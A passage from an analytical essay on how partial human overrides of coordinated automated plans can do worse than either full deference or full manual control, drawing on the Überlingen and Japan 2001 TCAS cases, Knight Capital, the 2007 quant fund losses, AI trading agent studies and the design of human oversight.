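The BFU states that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened, which would have amounted to full manual control. It gives no calculation, but the recorded heights support the conclusion. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at about 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when the aircraft collided, slightly below the height the controller had assigned, so they would have passed 1,000 to 1,100 feet apart.

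This estimate assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have descended the same way without TCAS. Without it, they might have started later, because they had been watching the Boeing on the TCAS display for more than a minute and expected to have to avoid it. At 2,000 feet per minute, a 5-second delay would have reduced the separation by about 170 feet, which still leaves a wide margin. They might also have descended faster at first, with no conflicting advisory to discuss.

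The four combinations resemble the invented example of two airliners at the start. All the heights except the collision are rough estimates.

| | Boeing descends, as TCAS advised | Boeing stays level, as the controller expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised | Up to 1,400 feet (full deference) | Up to 700 feet |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | 0 feet, collision (what happened) | 1,000 to 1,100 feet (full manual control) |

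The outcome at Überlingen was therefore worse than either full deference or full manual control would have produced. This is stronger evidence than the Swiss near miss of 2011, where the controllers' plan might have come too late to work. The controller at Überlingen was also late, because keeping the aircraft at the required separation meant giving the instruction by 21:33:49, a minute before he did. But he still had time to prevent a collision, which takes much less space than the rules require.

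### What the controller and the crews did not know

The controller did not know that the Boeing's crew had received a TCAS advisory to descend. Aircraft did not send advisories to controllers automatically, so he depended on the crew to report theirs by radio. The Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory 12 seconds before the traffic warning, so at first the captain had to fly and handle the radio alone. The controller and the Tupolev's crew were then using the frequency, and the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" as soon as it was free, 23 seconds after the advisory began and 13 seconds before the collision.

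The controller did not hear them. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved, and moved to another workstation, where an Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen was calling on a different frequency.

His radar would not have helped much either, because it updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12, it showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within normal tolerance. The next update came at 21:35:24, 8 seconds before the collision. The BFU is inconsistent about which update could have revealed the descent, but doubts that the controller would have had time after either to work out a safe instruction.

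The Tupolev's crew did not know what the Boeing's crew had been told. The instructor may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft a complementary advisory. If he thought of "climb" as advice to his own aircraft alone, it would have seemed reasonable to prefer an urgent instruction from a controller who could see both aircraft on radar. The controller told the crew that the traffic was to their right, when it was to their left. Nine seconds before the collision, the instructor was still asking where it was.

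The Boeing's captain could have heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend, but his own advisory began during the last second of that message, and the BFU thinks he probably never connected the two. His copilot was not yet wearing a headset.

The night was clear and each crew saw the other aircraft's lights, but they could not judge its relative height in the dark. An aircraft on a collision course stays in almost the same place in the window and looks small until the last few seconds.

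### Why the Tupolev's crew followed the controller

The BFU named the crew's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the accident, alongside the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. But it also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules, which make the crew's choice easier to understand.

The Tupolev's flight manual described following air traffic control instructions correctly, together with keeping a visual lookout, as the most important means of avoiding a collision. It called TCAS an additional instrument and listed the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that the controller's instructions took priority, but it also instructed pilots to follow advisories that conflicted with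 a controller's clearance.

International rules were no clearer. ICAO's operating procedures stated that nothing in them should prevent captains from using their "best judgement and full authority". ICAO did clearly warn against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Under Russia's right-of-way rules, a pilot who saw an aircraft to the left at the same height was to descend, which is what the Tupolev's crew did. The BFU concluded, however, that right-of-way rules had no practical effect on this accident.

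The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, its summary of the accident, that each crew followed its own operational procedures. This is true of the Boeing's crew but oversimplifies the position of the Tupolev's crew, whose manual gave priority to the controller's instructions but also prohibited the manoeuvre they made. They could not have complied with both the manual and the controller.

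Gaps in training made the conflict harder to resolve. TCAS was not compulsory inside Russia, the airline had no simulator equipped with it, and neither of the Tupolev's two pilots had ever responded to a real advisory. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but their exercises did not include a controller contradicting TCAS.

The timing also made TCAS harder to obey. The instructor had already ordered the descent when the advisory came, so he would have had to reverse a manoeuvre that seemed to be solving the problem. The copilot probably understood TCAS better, but he had no assigned role and did not press the point after the instructor decided.

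### The failures that came first

TCAS would not have issued advisories if the controller had noticed the conflict earlier. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar scales.

Technicians were also working on the control centre's computers that night. Their work disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know it was missing. An audible alert still worked, but it sounded only 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the room heard it.

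The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty. The controller lost time trying to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, had received their own conflict alert and tried eleven times to call Zurich, starting almost two minutes before the collision, but could not get through. Regulations required them to coordinate with Zurich before contacting aircraft in its airspace.

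*Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004), written for EUROCONTROL, argued that the BFU had examined the crews' response and the staffing thoroughly but had said too little about assessing the risks of maintenance work beforehand. Johnson matched the BFU's 19 recommendations to the causes it had named and found no matching cause for two that addressed important problems, one on planning and announcing maintenance work and the other on backup telephones. He also found that Swiss air traffic organisations had missed the chance to learn from two earlier near misses with similar features.

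Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

Johnson's argument limits how much of the accident selective override can explain. One crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller, which explains why two aircraft that could still have missed each other collided, but not why they came so close. Better planning of that night's maintenance might have prevented the accident without any change to how pilots use TCAS.

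### The near-collision over Japan

The earlier case took place in daylight on 31 January 2001, off the coast near Yaizu. Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing after leaving Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10 arriving from South Korea, was cruising at 37,000 feet. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission published its report in July 2002.

A trainee controller working under supervision had forgotten about the DC-10. An alert appeared on the radar display at 15:54:15. The trainee confused the two aircraft and, at 15:54:27, told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet.

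Within three seconds of the end of that instruction, TCAS issued a command to descend to the DC-10's crew and a command to climb to the 747's crew. The 747's crew were already accepting the controller's instruction, and the words "climb, climb, climb" are audible in the background of their radio reply. They said they could see the other aircraft, and they continued with the descent. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft began to descend at 15:54:43.

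The controllers could not separate the two aircraft. The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn right but got no reply. The supervisor took over and ordered "JAL957" to descend, but no such flight was in the area. The supervisor then told the 747 to climb and again got no reply. The aircraft descended together for about 20 seconds, and their recorded heights never differed by more than about 100 feet.

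The pilots avoided a collision by eye. At 15:55:05, the 747's nose began to drop further, and the DC-10's pilot switched from pushing the controls forward to pulling them back. Both crews were now acting against their TCAS advisories, which were still for the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. But their manoeuvres were compatible, and the 747 passed under the DC-10. As in the theory of the second best, a second departure from the plan helped offset the effect of the first.

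Secondary accounts disagree about who prevented a collision. Fullbrook (2002), a news article, credits the DC-10's pilot, while *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* (2022), an entry on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, credits the 747's crew. The flight recorders show that both acted. In the six seconds before the aircraft passed each other at 15:55:11, the 747 lost about 800 feet and the DC-10 about 500.

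Accounts of the distance differ too. Fullbrook put it at 10 metres (33 feet). The commission's recorded heights suggest a vertical gap of 100 to 200 feet, though it cautions that these data contain some error. Officially, 9 people were seriously hurt and 91 had minor injuries. All were on the 747, whose sudden dive threw people and serving carts around the cabin. SKYbrary also gives a total of 100 injured.

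### The three outcomes in Japan

If both crews had followed TCAS, they would almost certainly have passed safely. The 747 stopped climbing at 37,200 feet. Even if it had only levelled off there, a normal TCAS descent by the DC-10 would have left about 900 feet between the two aircraft.

The trainee's mistaken instruction would probably have worked too if neither aircraft had carried TCAS. The DC-10 would have stayed at 37,000 feet. At the rate it was descending before its final dive, the 747 would have been about 1,000 feet lower when they crossed. These are rough estimates from the recorded heights, and the one for the 747 is less certain than its equivalent for Überlingen because it assumes that the supervisor would not have countermanded the trainee. The supervisor's later order to climb could have brought the 747 back toward the DC-10.

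With that reservation, the mixed response in Japan was also worse than both alternatives. The wrong flight number produced an instruction that could have separated the aircraft by itself but contradicted TCAS. If the trainee had correctly told the DC-10 to descend, the instruction would have agreed with TCAS, and the 747 would have had no reason to descend.

### What two accidents show about frequency

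Twice in 17 months, trained, experienced crews turned two workable plans into a collision course without anyone acting recklessly. The cases involved different countries and airlines, so the problem was not peculiar to the Tupolev's crew or to Russian manuals.

These two cases cannot show how often following a controller instead of TCAS ends badly, because investigators studied them for their bad outcomes. Estimating the risk would also require counting the encounters in which a crew made the same choice and passed the other aircraft safely. There may be many. A controller who doesn't know what TCAS has advised will sometimes choose the same direction by chance, which leaves no conflict to investigate. Few pilots in the EUROCONTROL survey described earlier reported a conflict between a controller's instruction and TCAS, but the survey took place long after the rules had changed.

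The two cases may also make TCAS look better than it is compared with controllers, because a crew that ignored a poor advisory without incident would attract much less attention. The simulations are a better guide to the average effect of following TCAS. The cases are more useful as evidence that crews face conflicts between TCAS and controllers in real flights.

### The rule that followed

The Japanese investigators released an interim report a year before Überlingen. According to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), they recommended that the government review communication between pilots and controllers, improve controllers' training and study how pilots respond to collision warnings. These proposals were sensible, but they did not settle whether a pilot should follow the controller or the collision warning when the two conflict.

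In its final report, dated 11 days after Überlingen, the Japanese commission asked ICAO to state explicitly in its procedures that pilots should comply with resolution advisories and that manoeuvring against them is dangerous. The BFU made a similar recommendation on 1 October 2002. ICAO accepted both recommendations and amended its rules in November 2003, according to *2001 Japan Airlines mid-air incident*, an encyclopedia entry. An advisory now takes priority over a controller's instruction.

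The opposite rule, that every crew puts the controller first, would in principle also have prevented both accidents, because the Boeing at Überlingen and the DC-10 in Japan would have stayed level. The BFU gives a good reason to prefer TCAS, which is that TCAS issues an advisory only when other means of separation, including the controller, have already failed or are failing, and by then there is no time to discuss it. TCAS can also instruct both crews at once, while a controller has to speak to them one at a time.

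The rule fully protects a crew only if the other crew follows it too. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen did what the rule now requires, and they died because the Tupolev's crew did not. The rule has not eliminated such conflicts, as the Swiss near miss of 2011 showed.

ICAO also tells controllers not to try to change an aircraft's path after its pilot has reported responding to an advisory. This rule was already in place before 2002, but it could not help at Überlingen because the controller gave both of his instructions before the Boeing's crew reported that they were responding to one.

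The BFU lists warnings of more immediate dangers that take priority over TCAS: approaching ground, an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift) and wind shear (a sudden change in wind). A pilot about to hit a mountain or lose control cannot safely put avoiding another aircraft first.

Declining an advisory is different from manoeuvring against it. Under the Boeing operator's manual, crews could disregard an advisory if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain that they did not need to change course, but they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. German guidance made the same distinction because the system may be coordinating with another aircraft without the pilot's knowledge. The simulations described earlier support this distinction.

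## Trading: partial interventions in hedges, order systems and funds

Suppose a trading algorithm predicts that share A will do better than share B but cannot predict whether the whole market will rise or fall. It buys $100 of A and sells $100 of B short, which means borrowing shares of B, selling them and buying them back later. The two trades form a hedge because the short sale makes money when B falls, which offsets the loss on A in a falling market.

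A trader who dislikes short selling blocks the short sale of B but lets the purchase of A go through. A then falls 4% and B falls 6%. The full trade would have lost $4 on A and gained $6 on B, for a net gain of $2. The partial trade loses $4, which is worse than making either the full trade or no trade.

The same override can also increase the profit. If A rises 6% and B rises 4%, the full trade again gains $2, but the trader who blocked the short sale gains $6.

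| Trade | Market falls (A −4%, B −6%) | Market rises (A +6%, B +4%) | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A and short B | +$2 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy A only | −$4 | +$6 | +$1 |
| Short B only | +$6 | −$4 | +$1 |
| No trade | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Blocking the short sale therefore costs $1 on average and replaces a certain gain with an uncertain result. The interaction term is 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0, because profits on the two shares add up. The partial trade did worse than both alternatives in the falling market only because the trader removed the half that would have made money.

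The result changes if large losses matter more than small gains. Suppose the firm fails if it loses more than $3, and survival scores 1 and failure 0. The two whole plans, the full trade and no trade, each score 1, and each half-trade scores 0.5 on average. The interaction term is now 1 and the gap between the whole plans is zero, so on this scale either half-trade is worse than both whole plans. Borrowing makes such failures more likely, and firms often borrow heavily for hedged trades because the trades look safe. If the firm has $25 of its own money behind the trade, the $2 gain is an 8% return and the $4 loss is 16% of that money.

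The trader may still have a good reason to block the short sale, such as news that another company is about to bid for B. They could then short a fund that tracks the whole market instead. In the example, buying A and shorting the fund gains $1 whether the market rises or falls 5%. To make this substitution, the trader has to know the purpose of shorting B, which they couldn't learn from an approval screen that shows one order at a time.

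Exchanges can also remove half of a hedge. Many cryptocurrency traders use perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and never expire. If prices move so fast that losing traders cannot pay and the exchange's insurance fund runs out, the exchange forcibly closes winning positions held by solvent traders. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), several major exchanges did this on 10 and 11 October 2025, and *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes it as the largest episode of its kind. If a trader owned a coin and had shorted it as a hedge, closing the short would have locked in its gains but removed protection against any further fall. Although the exchanges were applying a rule rather than overriding anyone's plan, the trader would be left with the same exposure as if a supervisor had cancelled the short.

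### Knight Capital's partial repair

On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital made a software failure worse by undoing part of a change that only worked as a whole. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start that day. Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent one or more smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The new code for the router reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest Power Peg. After that change,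 Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete.

A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

While the system was still trading, the staff tried to fix it by returning the seven working servers to the previous version of the code, often a sensible response to a faulty update. Customers' orders still carried the flag, however, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

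| | Flagged orders arrive | No flagged orders arrive |
|---|---|---|
| New code on the server | Router works as intended | New code stays idle |
| Old code on the server | Power Peg sends orders without stopping | Router works as it did before |

Knight could safely have run the new code with flagged orders or the old code without them. The staff's repair combined the old code with flagged orders. The faulty eighth server could have gone unnoticed in the days before because its old code was harmless until flagged orders arrived.

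In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted orders immediately. Knight would still have had to sell what it had already bought, and some customers would have had to wait or trade elsewhere. But the loss averaged about $10 million a minute, and if it grew evenly, disconnecting after 10 minutes would have avoided more than three quarters of it. The SEC does not say when the staff removed the new code or how many trades came from each server, so it is unknown how much the failed repair added to the loss.

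Knight had no procedure for halting the router and, according to the SEC, should have given its technical staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new position came from. Their monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem and did not display the limits Knight had set. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

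The partial repair was worse than either leaving the seven servers alone or disconnecting the router. But the staff were repairing a fault, not overruling a sound plan, and leaving the system alone would have meant accepting the decisions of a server that was already losing money. The case is therefore good evidence that a partial repair can spread a fault, but weak evidence of how often people wrongly override working systems. According to a 2013 SEC press release, Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first case under its rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

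### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Several hedge funds that relied on mathematical models lost heavily between 7 and 9 August 2007, although the main US share index rose on the first two of those days. Many of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they balanced shares they owned against shares they had shorted, as in the hedge above but with hundreds or thousands of shares. The following week, newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

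The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of a similar type. Each day, it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better, with larger positions in shares that had moved further from the average. The amount for each share was

−(1/*N*) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday),

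where *N* is the number of shares. If the average share rose 1%, the strategy bought a share that had fallen 1% and shorted an equal amount of one that had risen 3%.

This strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund needed almost four times as much leverage to earn the same return. Khandani and Lo therefore assumed leverage of 8 to 1, or $100 of shares owned and $100 shorted for every $25 of the fund's own money.

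With that leverage, the strategy gained 2.01% on Monday 6 August, lost 4.64%, 11.33% and 11.43% over the next three days, then gained 23.67% on Friday. A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost only 1.72%, the sum of the daily returns. The same figures give a rough idea of what happened to funds that reduced their positions partway through.

| What the fund did | Return for the week |
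|---|---|
| Held its positions all week | −1.7% |
| Halved them at Wednesday's close | −7.8% |
| Closed them at Wednesday's close | −14.0% |
| Halved them at Thursday's close | −13.6% |
| Closed them at Thursday's close | −25.4% |
| Held no positions all week | 0% |

Every fund that cut its positions midway did worse than both a fund that held on and one that never traded. Cutting locked in losses because a fund with smaller positions gained less from the rebound. It would have cost even more in practice, since these figures leave out the expense of selling quickly in a falling market. However, a fund that never traded is only a proxy for full manual control, because managers without models would have held some positions.

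As with the hedge, this result requires no interaction between the parts. Daily returns add up, so the interaction term is zero. The funds that cut their positions were in the market on the wrong days. Someone who stayed out until Thursday's close and then adopted the strategy would have gained 23.67%, and Khandani and Lo suggest that new investors with money to invest may have helped cause the rebound by doing something similar.

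### Why cutting was still reasonable

No manager could know on Thursday evening that prices would rebound on Friday. A fund that started with $25 of its own money and lost 25.4% had about $18.65 left to support $200 of positions, which raised its leverage from 8:1 to nearly 11:1. To return to 8:1, it had to close about a quarter of its positions. If it had kept them all and continued to lose at Thursday's rate, it would have run out of money within seven trading days.

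Many funds may also have had no choice but to cut their positions, because their lenders limited borrowing and could demand repayment if losses continued. Khandani and Lo call the cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". They point out that keeping the positions required credit as well as courage, so a heavily indebted fund could not wait out the losses as a fund without debts could. Some cuts may have followed the funds' own rules for limiting losses, in which case nobody overrode the system.

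The stronger dependence was between funds. Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one or more large funds quickly closed their positions, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. This pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had shorted. When these funds cut their positions too, which was sensible for each fund on its own, they moved prices further in the same direction and caused more losses for the others.

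But the funds made similar trades because they had studied the same historical data and many used the same commercial software to measure risk, not because anyone had designed them to coordinate. Khandani and Lo describe the funds' cuts as "unintentionally coordinated". The funds had no joint plan to break, unlike the two aircraft, for which a machine had chosen compatible moves before one crew departed from them. August 2007 shows how separate automated strategies can become dependent on each other without anyone intending it, which makes the effects of intervening in one of them hard to predict.

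The explanation also rests on indirect evidence. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records, simulated only one simple strategy and ignored trading costs. Khandani and Lo (2011), a later article with the same main title, used more detailed data and found that a simulated strategy of rapid buying and selling lost money that week but was profitable before and after. However, portfolios based on longer-term measures of value suggested that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year. Holding on for a week may not have been enough for a fund with such a portfolio. The working-paper version traced the selling to 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer period on the morning of 6 August, so some of the damage started before most managers could have known there was a problem.

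### Accounts that followed a formula

Ordinary investors can face a slower version of the same choice. Joel Greenblatt, a fund manager, published a formula for picking shares in good companies at low prices, and his firm then offered two kinds of account based on it. Automatic accounts bought and sold the formula's top-ranked shares on a schedule. Clients with self-managed accounts picked from the same list and decided when to trade. Greenblatt (2012) compared the first two years of results in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*.

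| | Total return over two years |
|---|---|
| Automatic accounts, after expenses | 84.1% |
| Self-managed accounts, after expenses | 59.4% |
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | 62.7% |

The self-managed accounts did worse than full deference to the formula and slightly worse than the market index. The index is a useful comparison because a client could have bought an index fund, but it does not measure what the same people would have earned by choosing shares without the formula's list, which might have been much less. The figures therefore do not establish that the mixture was worse than both full deference and full manual control.

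Greenblatt gives several reasons for the gap. Clients avoided companies with well-known problems, many of which later became the biggest winners. They sold after losses without replacing the shares, and they bought more after gains. Holding cash could account for the whole gap. If the formula returned 84.1%, a client who kept about 29% of their money in cash and followed the formula with the rest would have earned roughly 59.4%. Holding cash would also have reduced losses in a falling market, so a comparison over two years of rising prices may exaggerate the value of following the formula. *Algorithmic Trading vs Human-Led Strategies*, a review, reports that the better approach over longer periods depends on market conditions. Systematic funds tended to limit losses in recent downturns, while managers who used their own judgement gained more in recoveries.

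Clients also chose their own account type, and more than 90% chose the automatic one. Those who managed their own shares may have differed from the rest in experience, patience or willingness to take risks, so the gap does not measure what would happen if a typical automatic client switched. Greenblatt's firm advised the accounts, which gave him a commercial interest in the result. He reported only overall returns, not the number of accounts or how much their returns varied.

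The best self-managed account belonged to a client who bought shares from the list and then did nothing for two years. Greenblatt takes this as a sign that less trading is better, but the client also ignored the formula's schedule. The account was the best of an unknown number, so luck may explain much of its success. There is little reason to blame the other clients' results on broken coordination, because rejecting one share leaves the advice about the next largely unchanged, as with the retail merchants' overrides described earlier. However, a client who rejects enough shares loses some of the protection of diversification.

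### When mixing paid

In a controlled experiment, people who combined manual and automated trading earned more than others. In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), 137 people traded a single share in small groups over 15 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 50 cents a period and nothing at the end, so its true value started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents each period. Some groups could only trade manually, while others could also use simple robots that bought or sold at a chosen price.

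In some groups with robots, people could stop a robot at any time, while in others it had to keep running until the end of the period. Asparouhova and colleagues did not find that prices stayed closer to the share's true value when people could not stop the robots, as one might expect if interrupting them were generally harmful. However, only six groups traded with robots they could not stop.

Average earnings were by design the same in every condition, apart from random dividends, because one trader's gain was another's loss. The experiment therefore cannot show whether mixed trading makes a whole group richer. Among people with access to robots, earnings rose with the number of robots they launched but fell with the share of orders they left to them. The highest earners used robots and also traded a lot by hand.

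Asparouhova and colleagues did not assign people to mix manual and robot trading, and they suggest that the skill needed to use robots at the right time may also make someone a better manual trader. Even so, the result counts against any general rule that people should leave trading software alone. These robots followed simple instructions that the participants chose, and participants could add manual orders without disrupting a larger plan.

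A trader can also choose among an algorithm's suggestions. Quantpedia's *Combining Discretionary and Algorithmic Trading* describes a study by Carlo Zarattini and Marios Stamatoudis in which a trader selected from shares that had jumped in price between one day's close and the next day's opening. A hypothetical portfolio of the chosen trades gained nearly 4,000% over eight years, or almost 60% a year. Under the theory, selective override can work in such a case because rejecting one suggestion does not make another worse, though the result is far from proof of what the trader would have earned with real money.

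### AI trading agents in 2026

Large records of AI trading agents now exist, but they contain more evidence about how people set the agents up than about what happens when someone overrides them. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two systems that their own laboratory had built. In the first, 3,505 accounts, each with its own AI agent, traded cryptocurrency with real money for three weeks. Account owners could adjust five sliders, for settings such as risk and trade size, and send their agents written instructions.

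Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, but 41% of the 87 owners who used the sliders and never the chat did. These owners were a small, self-selected group, and setting a slider is also a form of human control, so their results are only weak evidence that people do better when they interfere less. Owners who wrote instructions were much more likely to profit if the instructions were concrete and included numbers. The three-week record is therefore at least as consistent with the view that clear instructions help as with the view that intervention hurts.

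The second system gives a better example of settings that depend on each other. Of 6,400 positions, 205 were liquidated, meaning the exchange closed them because losses had used up too much of the money behind them. Agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum accounted for 128 of these liquidations but only about 11% of the positions. Trend-following agents at lower frequencies held 411 positions, none of which were liquidated. A user who raises only the frequency might therefore increase the risk of the whole strategy far more than the slider indicates. Barton and colleagues did not assign these settings at random, so other differences between users may explain part of the pattern.

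There is also little reason to think that full deference to these agents is the safe choice, and if an agent's plan is weak, overriding it can do less harm. In the second system, 41% of completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of the human ones. Most of the agents traded with simulated money at live prices.

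The first system also had some of the crowding that hurt funds in 2007. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of its 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. They all used the same language model, but nobody had designed them to act together. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business, cites research that the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira presented to European regulators in June 2025. The research found that trading strategies based on language models could create risks for the whole financial system. An owner who stops one such agent cannot see how many others are about to sell.

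The closest recent case to blocking half of a hedge involved automatic exits. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,627 positions taken by four AI agents at their company, Hygentra. Most trades were simulated at live prices, and 18% involved real orders. For each position, the agent set two prices at which the software would close it, a stop to limit the loss and a target to take the profit. Between 13 and 25 August 2026, a configuration setting disabled both kinds of automatic exit, which the paper lists among the human interventions.

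Suppose an agent buys at $100 with a stop at $99 and a target at $102.50. If the exits are off and nobody closes the position, a fall to $95 loses five times the planned amount, and a rise to $110 gains four times the planned amount. Like the blocked short sale, the intervention adds risk but may or may not lose money. Naja and colleagues report the agents' results with and without the trades affected by the outage, but this comparison doesn't show what the same trades would have earned with working exits. They also note that outside researchers usually lack records of when people intervened, which makes it hard to separate an agent's performance from its owner's.

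## Designing human oversight for systems that coordinate

A trader who sees orders one at a time on an approval screen has little way of knowing that an order they reject is half of a hedge. Better design can prevent some of the damage from such overrides while still letting people intervene. Designers can decide in advance whose instruction takes precedence, how much of the plan an override covers, who is told about it and what happens to the rest. Each choice has drawbacks, and most of the evidence about them comes from aviation.

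### A priority rule, and an autopilot that follows it

If two authorities can contradict each other, a rule fixed in advance lets everyone know which one to follow. Since 2003, pilots have had to follow a resolution advisory from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, rather than a controller's instruction. Crews don't need to discuss this during the emergency, because each can assume that the other will obey TCAS too. But that assumption is often wrong, because crews respond weakly or not at all to many advisories.

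Airbus's solution is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. According to its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic warning arms a special autopilot mode, which engages if an RA follows. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS requires. Once the danger has passed, it heads back toward the selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute. The crew can take over at any time. IFALPA, the international pilots' association, also wants pilots to keep the option of flying the manoeuvre by hand, according to its *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

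*VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011), from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, estimates what would happen if other aircraft also had this system. In its simulations, about 20% of crews without the system ignored their advisories. The table shows the risk ratios for automatic manoeuvres at 0.25 g. With no automatic responses, the ratio was 32.3%.

| Share of TCAS aircraft with automatic response | Delay | Crews who ignored TCAS before still do | Every aircraft with the system responds |
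|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 seconds | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| All | 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| Half | 7 seconds | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| All | 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

Almost all of the benefit came from compliance. With a 4-second delay, fitting the system to every aircraft reduced the ratio by 19.8 percentage points if every aircraft then responded, but by only 1.4 points if the crews who had ignored TCAS kept ignoring it.

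When the system had a 7-second delay and the same crews still ignored TCAS, it increased the risk, and the risk rose further when more aircraft were fitted with it. The simulated autopilot also took 7 seconds to react when TCAS strengthened or reversed an advisory, slower than the pilots it replaced. SESAR therefore recommended a delay of no more than 4 seconds. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, Airbus aircraft start the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds, so the slowest responses exceed the recommended maximum.

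One drawback of responding to TCAS automatically is that it disrupts the controller's plan more often. In one simulated encounter, the controller planned for the two aircraft to cross altitudes. When one crew ignored TCAS, the aircraft crossed as planned and passed 1,000 feet apart. When both aircraft responded automatically, TCAS kept them from crossing and they passed 850 feet apart. Both outcomes were safe, so the automatic response disrupted a plan that would have worked.

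Reliable compliance can also let the machine intervene less often. SESAR tested a version of TCAS that waited 3 seconds longer before issuing an advisory, paired with an autopilot that responded after 2 seconds. This reduced the risk ratio by about 60%, almost as much as the 4-second system, and avoided some unnecessary advisories to aircraft that were about to level off safely. But in one rare type of encounter, the extra wait reduced the vertical miss distance from 1,200 feet to 50 feet.

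Pilots seem willing to let the autopilot respond to resolution advisories. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on for 91% of the advisories. In some of the other cases, crews may have flown the manoeuvre correctly by hand. Adoption of the system has been slower on older types. SKYbrary reports that only 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft had it enabled in September 2021, although some of the rest already had the necessary equipment.

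A fixed priority also stops the other side from correcting the favoured side's mistakes. Giving the machine priority makes sense in the last seconds before a collision. The case for it is much weaker when an AI system plans a night's computing work, because a person may have hours to check the plan.

### Overriding a whole plan or a separable part

An interface can limit overrides to complete units, such as both halves of a hedge or a single action that nothing else depends on. Suppose a plan consists of independent pairs of actions. As in the earlier example, each pair is worth 10 under the machine's plan, 6 under the person's plan and 2 if the person replaces only one action. The person has a 10% chance of objecting to each action.

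If the person can replace single actions, 81% of the system's action pairs stay intact, 1% switch entirely to the person's plan, and 18% mix the two plans, for an average value of 8.52. If objecting to one action replaces the whole pair with the person's plan, the average rises to 9.24.

The better choice depends on what the mixtures are worth. If each mixture were worth 8, replacing single actions would give an average of 9.60, and replacing whole pairs would still give 9.24. People should therefore be able to replace a single action if the resulting mixture is better than their own complete plan, but should replace the whole unit if the mixture is worse.

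To apply this rule, designers have to know which actions belong together. Knight Capital's staff would have needed to know that the new code and the order flag were one unit. People can still break the plan if the software groups too few actions, but if it groups too many, someone who objects to one action has to give up many good ones.

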